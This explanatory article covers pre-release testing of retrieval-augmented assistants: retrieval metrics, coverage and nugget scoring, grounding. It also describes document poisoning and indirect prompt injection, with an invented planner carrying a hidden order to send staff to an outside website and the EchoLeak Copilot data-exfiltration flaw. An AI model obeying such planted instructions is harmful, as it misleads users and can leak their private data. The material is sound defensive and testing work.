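# Testing a retrieval-augmented system before release: relevance, coverage, grounding and resistance to instructions hidden in documents

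## How a retrieval-augmented system works and what is tested before release

A retrieval-augmented system searches a collection of documents and uses a language model to write an answer from the results. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Companies use it when a model needs information missing from its training data, such as internal rules, recent events or a customer's own files. The developer can update the answers by changing the documents, without retraining the model, and the answers can include citations that readers can check.

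The system has two main parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever ranks passages, which are pieces of documents short enough to index and read, and sends the top few to the generator. The generator is a language model that writes the answer from the question and those passages. Either part can fail while the other works, and the two failures may look alike in the answer, so developers test the parts separately as well as together. Before release, they check whether the retriever finds the right passages, whether the answer covers the question, whether the passages support the answer, and what happens when somebody adds a hostile document to the collection.

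In an invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from the company's policy documents. An employee asks how many unused leave days carry over into the next year and when she must use them by. Under the current leave policy, five days carry over and staff must use them by 31 March. An older policy, replaced at the start of 2026, allowed ten days until 30 June. A correct answer has two parts, five days and 31 March, and should cite the current policy.

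### From the documents to the answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages: the sources, the indexing that makes them searchable, retrieval, prompt assembly, generation, and delivery of the response. The answer to the leave question can go wrong in many ways during the first four stages, before the model generates any text.

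The company starts by collecting documents, perhaps from a staff handbook, a shared drive and an email archive. If the current leave policy is missing, no later stage can supply it, and the assistant can at best say that it found nothing. The collection will hold two answers if the old policy is left in alongside the new one. If many people can add files, one of them can also plant a false one. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by putting malicious content into the collection, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on this stage, for instance by checking where documents come from. Developers can test for this danger by planting false documents in a copy of the collection and seeing whether the answers change.

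Next, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. In the common design, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. A program that splits text by counting characters may leave "five days" at the end of one passage and "31 March" at the start of the next, or may separate both from a heading that restricts the rule to full-time staff. Longer passages keep more of a fact's conditions with it, but they also include irrelevant text that takes up room in the prompt. A coverage test can expose a bad split. It starts from a list of the facts that a good answer needs, here the number of days and the deadline, and checks whether the retrieved passages and the answer contain both.

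The retriever also turns the question into a vector, ranks the passages by their closeness to it and passes on the top few. The closest passage may still be the wrong one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives an example from software security, in which an engineer asks whether a flaw in the code library lodash is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw shares vocabulary with the question and ranks high. The release note announcing the fix is worded quite differently and ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents, so a system that uses only the top five passages misses it.

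Bacellar measured how common such failures are in three real collections where later documents override earlier ones. A query passed only if the answer was correct and every overridden document among the top five came with a document that overrides it. Ordinary similarity search passed on 27.0% of queries about security advisories, 17.2% of those about overruled US Supreme Court decisions and 6.4% of those about drug records. A two-stage search, which finds the matching document and then looks for anything that overrides it, passed on 97.5%, 92.6% and 77.4%. Retrieving the wrong documents also led to wrong answers. When a patch existed for a flaw, the small model GPT-4o-mini answered that there was none in 39% of cases with ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage search.

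The two leave policies pose a different problem because they use nearly the same words. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) studied 892 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. Every version of such a fact matches the name in the question, so similarity doesn't help the retriever pick the current one. Murshed also compared two ways of managing an agent's stored facts, one with a retention policy and one that kept everything. Both methods ranked the same statement first for every test question. But when the statements had no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points for one model reading the statements and 65.6 for another. The rest of what the models read must account for this difference, and a score based only on the top statement would have been the same for both methods.

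Ranking metrics test this step by comparing the retriever's ranking of passages with labels for how well each passage answers the question, so they can be no more accurate than the labels. If a labeller marks both leave policies as relevant because both are about carrying over leave, a retriever that returns only the old one will score well.

Software then combines the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the top passages into a prompt. Even when the prompt includes the right passage, the generator may give the five days but leave out the deadline, which the coverage test catches. It may also add that a manager can grant an extension, which no document supports. Grounding tests look for unsupported claims like this by checking the answer against the passages. Citations need a separate check because a link to the leave policy can reassure readers even if the policy doesn't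 contain the claim beside it.

An answer can pass a grounding test and still be wrong. Suppose the retriever returns only the old policy and the assistant answers "ten days, by 30 June". The answer is complete and the retrieved text fully supports it, but the employee who relies on it will lose leave.

### False facts, injected instructions and honest errors

The personnel department wrote the old leave policy in good faith, and it was once correct, but nobody removed it from the collection when it became wrong. A poisoned document is one that somebody plants to make the system give a false answer or no answer. An injected instruction is text in a retrieved document that is meant to direct the model's behavior. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the assistant through a document instead of typing into it.

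| Document in the leave example | Origin | Effect on the assistant | How testers look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replaced policy, genuine but out of date | An oversight in the personnel department | It answers "ten days, by 30 June" | Retrieval tests whose labels accept only the current policy |
| A planted page with a false rule that leave never expires | An attacker | It answers that there is no deadline | Tests with poisoned documents |
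| A shared holiday planner with a hidden order to the assistant | An attacker | It sends staff to an outside website to "confirm" their leave | Tests with injected instructions, which count how often the attacker's goal comes about |

The categories overlap when somebody plants a document that contains commands, and Xu and colleagues classify such an attack by the point where it first acts. The difference still matters to a tester because a defence against one kind may not work against the other. A filter that searches for commands would miss the planted page, which contains only an ordinary sentence about leave. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injections or training the model to behave better can reduce the harm once bad text reaches the generator, but neither keeps poisoned documents out of the collection.

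Testing should cover outdated documents as well as deliberate attacks. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which an official position in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed, and gave models a document that supported the old position. They counted a failure only where the model had answered correctly without any document, so the failures came from retrieval and not from gaps in the model's knowledge. Without an instruction to trust the document, the outdated text overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. High accuracy without documents gave no protection, as a single outdated document per question overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Ahmed and colleagues call the effect poisoning,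 although the documents are genuine and nobody plants them.

The same models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials, so they can use retrieved text but have difficulty disregarding it when it is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether dates would help. They took 50 reversals, kept the old evidence and the question unchanged, and moved only the date of the question from before the reversal to after it. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence ceased to apply, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For the leave assistant, this suggests that putting an issue date on the old policy would help little, while stating that it lapsed on 31 December 2025 might help a good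 deal, at least with a large model.

### Why the generator can take document text for an order

A model can follow instructions hidden in a holiday planner because it receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions to follow from material to read.

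David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Attackers used to enter commands into the fields of web pages, and the databases behind the pages executed them. Parameterised queries solved this by ensuring that the database engine treats whatever a visitor enters only as data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete remedy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* similarly treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but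 not a hard security boundary.

Even strong models can confuse a user's words with pasted text when there is no attacker. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit a pasted text followed by a casual remark from the user that was not part of it. With only a line break between the two, the models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. A blank line did not help. Markers around the pasted text reduced the problem without removing it. The rate fell significantly in 19 of the 20 models, for example from 32.0% to 11.7% in GPT-5.6-sol and from 19.0% to 2.0% in Claude Opus 4.8. These figures do not estimate how often an attack would succeed, because here the user's words end up in the document, which is the opposite of what happens in an injection.

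Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models sets of conflicting instructions that no single reply could satisfy. In one trial, the operator's policy, the repository settings, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different style for naming data fields. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result, although the usual order of priority puts the operator first and tool results below the user.

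Across the study, the order of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. Of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Every Qwen model usually followed later lines over an operator's policy placed at the start, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models, when they acted, usually followed the policy. By the study's keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so a user would seldom get a warning. The conflicts were between harmless instructions and the models were not the strongest available, but the results still give developers reason to repeat the injection tests after changing the model or rearranging the prompt.

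How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the assistant can access. David C passes on a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. If the leave assistant can read only policies that are open to all staff, an injected instruction may mislead an employee but can expose little confidential information. If the assistant can also access payroll records and email, the instruction could do much more harm.

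Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves material from a user's emails and files, had that kind of access. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw that it named EchoLeak. Content from an outsider could make the assistant disclose a user's internal data without the user clicking anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that emails, spreadsheets and chats were at risk. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April and found further problems in May. When Aim published its findings on 11 June, Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that customers were unaffected. Microsoft's disclosure also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users had nothing further to do, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

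Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, according to its entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could have done. The entry also includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, which lists actual exploitation as "none".

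## Measuring whether the right passages are retrieved

To test a retriever, developers need questions for which they already know the right passages. Researchers call this resource a test collection. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe its three parts: the documents, the questions, and relevance judgments, which label how well each document answers each question. The company with the leave assistant already has the documents but still needs the questions and labels. Choosing either poorly can make a weak retriever look ready for release.

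### Real and synthetic questions

The easiest way to get test questions is to have a language model write them from the documents. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares such synthetic questions with real ones for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDF files, and 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions ("Session end date?" is typical). The synthetic questions drew on 165 sources, while the academic calendar alone was the source for a quarter of the student questions that had one.

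Kucia and Gawlik then measured the hit rate, the share of questions for which the right page is among the top five results. Three retriever set-ups scored 0.82 to 0.90 on the synthetic questions but only 0.53 to 0.55 on the students' questions. Even the lower scores may overstate how well the retrievers work. Always returning the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the students' questions, as much as the best retriever did. Those five pages can be identified only after the questions are known, but the comparison suggests that much of a score can come from a few popular pages.

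The synthetic questions also gave a misleading ranking of the retrievers. A hybrid set-up, which adds keyword matching to vector search, scored highest on them, at 0.896. On the students' questions it scored 0.527, below the 0.545 for the same database without keyword matching. It also took 2.70 seconds per query, compared with 0.33 seconds for the fastest set-up.

Nearly half of the students' questions, 157 of 322, had no single page that answered them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. A question written from a document always has an answer in the collection, so a purely synthetic test can't measure what the system does when the collection has no answer.

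The students answered a survey, and their answers may differ from what people type into a working system. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) used real search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They compared hybrid search with a slower method in which a language model first drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. The slower method increased the share of queries with any results by 32.9 percentage points on synthetic keyword queries and by 14.2 points on real queries. This measure is crude because a query counts as a success even if the results are irrelevant. Still, here too the synthetic queries made the slower method look more useful than it was on real queries.

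Synthetic questions are still useful for covering documents that people seldom ask about, and Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both kinds. Before release the leave assistant has no logs, but the personnel department's inbox probably contains real questions about leave. Another option is to ask staff to write questions. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) used 96 questions that employees of the telecoms company Orange wrote while reading pages of up to 1,000 words, marking the text that answered each one. Of these questions, 15 had no answer in the documents. Someone who writes a question with the page in view may still borrow its wording, which makes the passage easier to retrieve.

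### Relevant passages that nobody labelled

The first test collections were small enough for assessors to judge every document for every question. That is impossible with larger collections, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation organized by the US standards institute NIST, often uses pooling. The organizers merge the top results from many retrievers into a pool, and assessors judge only the documents in it. The scoring software treats every other document as not relevant.

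Some of those other documents are relevant. Soboroff and Awad recount how Zobel measured the effect on early TREC collections. For each retriever, he removed from the labels the relevant documents that only it had found, then scored it again. Including those documents had raised a retriever's score by an average of 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another, too little to invalidate most comparisons. Pooling works less well when the pool is small relative to the collection, because one common type of document can fill the pool and retrievers that find other types lose credit.

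A company usually has only one or two retrievers to fill its pool. Suppose staff label only the passages that the present retriever returns for the leave question. A new retriever then ranks a staff FAQ first, and the FAQ gives both the five days and the 31 March deadline. Nobody has labelled the FAQ, so it counts as irrelevant and the better retriever gets the lower score. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that public collections become less reliable in the same way, as new retrievers find relevant documents that nobody judged. Before comparing the two retrievers, the company can have people label any unlabelled passages in the new one's top five. For 100 questions, that is at most 500 labels. The company still won't know about relevant passages that neither retriever found.

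Labellers need a rule for what counts as relevant. *Still Fresh?* (2026) counts a document only if it supports at least one nugget, an atomic fact that a good answer should contain. An old leave policy that supports none of these facts would be excluded. Even with a clear rule, people disagree with each other and with their own earlier labels, but Soboroff and Awad note that comparisons between retrievers stay stable when the labels change. A retrieval score is therefore better evidence of which version does better on the same test set than of whether either version is good enough.

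### Precision, recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG

Suppose the assistant's retriever returns five passages for the leave question. The first contains the five-day rule, the second is the old policy, and the third contains the deadline. The last two are a page on sick leave and the holiday planner. The FAQ, which staff have now labelled as relevant, ranks ninth, so it never reaches the generator. The retriever has therefore returned two of the collection's three relevant passages, at ranks 1 and 3.

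In the formulas below, $r_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $R$ is the number of relevant passages in the whole collection. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ passages that are relevant, and recall at $k$ is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top $k$:

$$\text{Precision@}k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad\qquad \text{Recall@}k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

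Precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant passage:

$$\text{Reciprocal rank}=\frac{1}{\text{rank of the first relevant passage}}$$

Here it is 1/1, or 1. Testers usually report the mean over all questions, and *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses this mean alongside the hit rate.

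Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. It adds up the credit for the actual ranking (DCG) and divides it by the credit for the best possible ranking (IDCG):

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

The grade $g_i$ can take several values, so a very useful passage can count for more than a marginal one. With yes-or-no labels, it is 1 or 0. The retriever's ranking scores 1 for the first passage and 0.5 for the third, for a total of 1.5. The best ranking would put the three relevant passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so nDCG is 1.5/2.13, or about 0.70. The best ranking has to include the FAQ, even though the retriever missed it. If the software built that ranking from only the two relevant passages that the retriever returned,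 nDCG would be 0.92.

Changing the ranking shows which failures each metric misses.

| Ranks of the relevant passages in the top five | Precision@5 | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (the example) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 only | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Precision and recall stay the same when the old policy moves above the current one, as in the third row. Precision also doesn't measure how many relevant passages the system missed, and recall doesn't measure how much irrelevant text the system retrieved. Reciprocal rank stays at 1 in the last row, although the deadline is missing. It suits questions that a single passage can answer, but the leave question needs more than one. nDCG changes in every row, but when it falls from 0.70 to 0.53, the developer can't tell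 from the score whether a passage is missing or has only moved down.

The number of relevant passages in the collection also limits precision at 5. If there are only three, it cannot exceed 0.60, so an average of 0.50 over many such questions would be close to the maximum. Recall has a different weakness, because the missing FAQ lowers the score even though the generator already has both facts.

All four metrics count passages rather than the facts in them. If a second copy of the five-day rule replaced the deadline passage at rank 3, every score in the first row would stay the same, but the generator would have no deadline to report.

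Two retrievers can have the same hit rate but differ in how much of the needed evidence they find. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) ran two keyword retrievers on six questions, each of which needed two supporting paragraphs out of ten. The retrievers tied on hit rate, at 0.833, and on mean reciprocal rank, at 0.750. But one had a recall of 0.750 and an nDCG of 0.704, while the other had 0.583 and 0.602. With either retriever, one in three answers was exactly correct. Six questions are too few to choose between the retrievers.

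### The TREC 2025 track

TREC's 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation applied these methods to much broader questions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 questions of two or three sentences each, which the organizers call narratives. One is about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Software generated the narratives from clusters of shorter queries, so they are partly synthetic too. Language models then split each narrative into subtopics, nine for the one about sport, and people reviewed and corrected the lists.

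The track had four layers of evaluation:

1. For relevance, assessors graded passages by the number of subtopics they covered.
2. For the content of the answers, assessors or language models checked which nuggets each answer contained and which subtopics those nuggets covered.
3. For support, they compared each sentence of an answer with the document it cited.
4. For agreement, the organizers compared machine-made labels with human ones.

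In the relevance layer, an unrelated passage got 0 and one with only general information got 1. A passage got 2 if it dealt with one subtopic, 3 if it dealt with two or three, and 4 if it dealt with four or more. For example, a text about sport as a mirror of society's values got 2, while another got 4 because it touched on pay, business, social effects and the popularity of different sports. Because the scale counts subtopics, even the best possible passage about athletes' pay alone gets only a 2. A retriever could also score well by returning many broad passages that all leave out the same subtopic.

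Twelve groups submitted 46 sets of results, called runs, for the retrieval task. NIST's assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, had time to judge documents for only 22 of the 105 narratives, and only from each group's three highest-priority runs. Other runs may therefore have lost credit for relevant passages that nobody judged. The table gives five runs' scores based on the human judgments.

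| Retrieval method | nDCG@30 | nDCG@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, from the University of Tokyo and Hitotsubashi University | 0.693 | 0.613 | 0.233 |
| Organizers' combination of two retrievers, with a reranker | 0.646 | 0.584 | 0.227 |
| The same combination without the reranker | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.227 |
| One vector retriever from that combination | 0.499 | 0.418 | 0.159 |
| BM25, a long-established keyword method | 0.347 | 0.290 | 0.111 |

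The Japanese team combined two keyword-style retrievers with two vector retrievers. According to its abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), it also used a language model to write hypothetical answers to help the search, and used one to reorder the results. Its nDCG was twice that of BM25. Its lead over the second-placed run, which scored 0.681, was much smaller, and with only 22 narratives, that lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

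The organizers' reranker raised nDCG@30 from 0.601 to 0.646 and left recall at 100 unchanged, because it improved the order without bringing more relevant passages into the top 100. The low recall scores don't necessarily mean the searches were poor. If a broad narrative had 400 relevant passages, a perfect list of 100 would have a recall of only 0.25.

The order of the runs depended on the cut-off. One run from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences came third at 30 passages, with 0.669, but scored only 0.486 at 100, well below the organizers' combination without a reranker. A developer whose generator reads five passages should therefore give most weight to scores at five. Machine judgments ranked whole runs much as human judgments did, but the two agreed less well on individual narratives.

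### Toolkit scores for context precision and context relevance

Few companies can pay assessors to grade thousands of passages. Evaluation toolkits such as Ragas offer scores in which a language model decides whether each passage is relevant. The documentation page Ragas' *Context Precision* defines its main score as follows, where $K$ is the number of passages retrieved:

$$\text{Context precision@}K=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Precision@}k\times r_k}{\text{number of relevant passages in the top }K}$$

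For the leave question, precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3. If the model's judgments match the human labels, the score is (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. If the retriever misses the deadline passage, both the sum and the number of relevant passages retrieved fall to 1, so the score rises to 1.00 even though the retriever has become worse.

Arora and colleagues examined the code of several toolkits and found that such scores often divide by the number of relevant passages retrieved, "hiding misses". Their own library divides by the number of relevant passages in the whole collection, so someone must label them first. Other formulas are also called context precision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the same sum by $K$. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) uses precision at $k$, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, as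 does a Ragas variant that compares document identifiers.

| Formula | Leave example | After the deadline passage drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Sum divided by relevant passages retrieved | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Sum divided by all relevant passages | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Sum divided by all passages retrieved | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Plain share of relevant passages | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A published target for context precision therefore means little without its formula.

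The scores also depend on what the model compares the passages with. In one version of the Ragas score, the model compares each passage with a reference answer, usually written by a person. If that answer gives five days and 31 March, the model should reject the old policy. Another version, context utilization, compares the passages with the assistant's own answer instead. If the assistant has wrongly answered "ten days, by 30 June", the old policy will look useful and the score may be high.

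Context relevance requires only the question and the retrieved passages, according to NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a service that runs the Ragas scores. Developers can therefore compute it for any question, including those from live use for which nobody has written an answer. In the original version, a model picked out the sentences needed to answer the question, and the score was their share of all the sentences retrieved. A low score can indicate that the retriever is filling the prompt with irrelevant text. But the score cannot show that a passage is missing, and it may not expose an outdated one. An old leave policy can answer a question about leave directly, so a model that sees only the question and that passage may have no reason to mark it down.

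Brabant tested how well toolkit scores track a measure based on human work. For the 96 Orange questions, he calculated what share of the words in the marked answer text appeared in the top five retrieved passages. The correlation between this word-level recall and two evaluators' average ratings of the answers was 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. When recall instead counted any appearance of the right document as a success, the correlation was only 0.05. For a company with long documents, finding the right document may be a poor sign that the generator received the right part of it.

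The contextual precision score from the DeepEval toolkit correlated with word-level recall at above 0.5, even though it doesn't use the marked text. Ragas scores that compare the spelling of passages instead of using a language model did very poorly, probably because the marked text was often much shorter than the retrieved passages.

A high correlation can also mislead. Claim recall, a retrieval score from the toolkit RAGChecker, correlated with the evaluators' ratings of the answers at nearly 0.7, about twice the figure for word-level recall. Brabant suspects that it partly reflects how hard each question is, not just retrieval. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a score that measured only difficulty would correlate with the ratings but give every retriever the same result. He had only one system and could not separate the two explanations, so he recommends checking such scores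 on at least two.

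## Measuring whether the needed information is covered

The ranking metrics count passages rather than facts, so a list of passages that repeat the same fact can score as well as a list that covers the whole question. Suppose five passages in the company's collection state that five days of leave carry over. They come from the leave policy, the staff handbook, an onboarding guide and two newsletters. Only two other passages give the 31 March deadline. One is a later part of the leave policy, and the other is in the staff FAQ, which also states that five days carry over.

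Coverage metrics count the different facts in the retrieved passages. Researchers first used them for short, ambiguous search queries, where one page of results had to serve people who wanted different things. They also suit retrieval-augmented systems, because retrieving the same fact five times adds little to the generated answer.

### Subtopic recall and alpha-nDCG

Subtopic recall at $k$ is the share of the needed facts that appear anywhere in the top $k$ passages. If $N$ is the set of needed facts and $N_i$ is the set of those in passage $i$, then:

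$$\text{Subtopic recall@}k=\frac{|N_1\cup N_2\cup\dots\cup N_k|}{|N|}$$

Neither the order of the passages nor the amount of repetition changes this score. Alpha-nDCG depends on both. A passage earns full credit for a fact that no higher-ranked passage contains, and less credit for each repetition:

$$\alpha\text{-DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_{n\in N_i}(1-\alpha)^{c_i(n)}$$

Here $c_i(n)$ is the number of higher-ranked passages that contain fact $n$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for repetition. At the common setting of 0.5, the second copy of a fact counts half as much as the first, and the third counts a quarter as much. As with ordinary nDCG, the final score is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible ranking.

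| Top five passages for the leave question | Precision@5 | nDCG@5 | Subtopic recall@5 | Alpha-nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of the five-day rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Five-day rule first, deadline third, the rest irrelevant | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Staff FAQ first, the rest irrelevant | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The only list that lacks the deadline gets perfect scores on precision and nDCG. Alpha-nDCG correctly ranks the FAQ first, but it scores the five repetitions slightly above the list with both facts, because each copy still adds to the score. With $\alpha$ raised to 0.9, the repetitions score 0.50 and the list with both facts scores 0.71. For a question that needs only two or three facts, subtopic recall is easier to interpret, provided the developer computes it for the number of passages the generator receives.

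### Scoring an answer by its nuggets

The generator can still omit a fact that the retriever found, so the answer needs its own test. TREC's assessors have tested answers since 2003 using nuggets, which are facts that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Assessors read the relevant documents and list the nuggets. They mark each one as "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. Then they read each system's answer and label every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by it. They compare meanings, so an answer that gives the deadline as "the last day of March" fully supports the nugget "31 March".

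The main TREC 2024 score, called Vital Strict, uses only the vital nuggets. All Strict uses the whole list:

$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{vital}}p_i}{\text{number of vital nuggets}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\sum_{i}p_i}{\text{number of nuggets}}$$

The value $p_i$ is 1 if the answer fully supports nugget $i$ and 0 if it supports it only partially or not at all. Suppose the leave assistant answers: "Under the policy in force since the start of 2026, you can carry over five days, but you need to use them early in the year."

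| Nugget | Importance | Label | $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unused days carry over | Vital | Support | 1 |
| Staff must use them by 31 March | Vital | Partial support | 0 |
| The rule took effect at the start of 2026 | Okay | Support | 1 |

Vital Strict is 1/2, or 0.50, and All Strict is 2/3, or 0.67. If the answer omitted the policy's start date, Vital Strict would stay at 0.50 and All Strict would fall to 0.33.

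Neither score penalises false additions. An answer that gave all three facts in the table and then added that staff could instead carry over ten days until 30 June would score 1.00 on both. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes a third category, the "avoid" nugget, which lowers the score of any answer that contains it. The old leave rule would be an obvious candidate. Avoid nuggets catch only the errors that somebody foresaw, so a separate grounding test must still check the answer's other claims.

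### Automating the nuggets

At TREC 2024, assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, and about one hour to edit a machine's draft. Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer to automate the work with a language model, GPT-4o. After another program picks out the relevant documents, GPT-4o reads them in turn and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then marks each nugget as vital or okay, and the software keeps the 20 most important. Finally, GPT-4o compares each answer with the nuggets, up to ten at a time.

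Pradeep and colleagues compared AutoNuggetizer's ranking of 45 runs with rankings from human assessors, who matched every nugget to the answers by hand. The assessors edited machine-drafted nuggets for 36 questions and wrote their own for another 20. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Vital Strict, tau was 0.887 with the edited nuggets and 0.727 with the handwritten ones. Some of that gap comes from the smaller number of questions, since tau was 0.826 on a 20-question subset of the edited group. The machine's drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them, which would make the higher figure a less independent check.

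Agreement was much weaker on single questions. The average tau per question was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the score and the type of nugget. AutoNuggetizer can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant over many questions, but it is a poor guide to why one answer about leave failed. When GPT-4o did only the matching, using the edited nuggets, the average tau per question for Vital Strict rose from 0.490 to 0.662.

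GPT-4o also marked more strictly than the assessors. Using the same edited nuggets, assessors labelled 35.6% as supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o labelled 27.2% and 18.7%. Partial support scores zero, so GPT-4o gives the same answers lower scores, and automatic scores aren't comparable with those from human assessors.

Dietz argues on principle that people should choose the nuggets and models should only match them. If a model chooses the nuggets and a similar model writes the answers, the score may reward whatever such models tend to write. Asking people to check the model's list is a weak remedy, because people under time pressure tend to approve what they see. In Dietz's prototype, an expert first highlights text or writes a note, such as one about crime linked to Mexico's avocado trade. A model then turns the note into a standard question and shows which answers would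 match it. Dietz gives no measurements of how well the tool works. For the leave assistant, the method would mean asking the personnel department which facts an employee must have. This should take minutes for most questions.

### How well retrieval coverage predicts answer coverage

Scoring answers takes more work than scoring retrieval because each new version of the system writes new answers, whereas labels on passages can be reused. If good retrieval coverage reliably led to complete answers, developers could run the easier test more often. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 15 text retrieval set-ups made from five search methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers. The study connected these to four pipelines that differ in how they search and write, and also tested ten video retrieval set-ups.

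One text task, NeuCLIR, had 19 requests for reports based on more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The table gives the correlation between the retriever's score and the share of nuggets in the final report, counting a nugget only if the report cited a document containing it. The first two columns of figures use alpha-nDCG, and the last uses ordinary nDCG with relevance labels only.

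| Pipeline | How it searches | Alpha-nDCG, single requests | Alpha-nDCG, set-up averages | Relevance nDCG, single requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | Once, with the original request | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | Adds two queries of its own | 0.35 | 0.49 | -0.01 |
| Bullet List | Writes ten queries | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| LangGraph | Searches again after looking for gaps | 0.33 | 0.29 | -0.02 |

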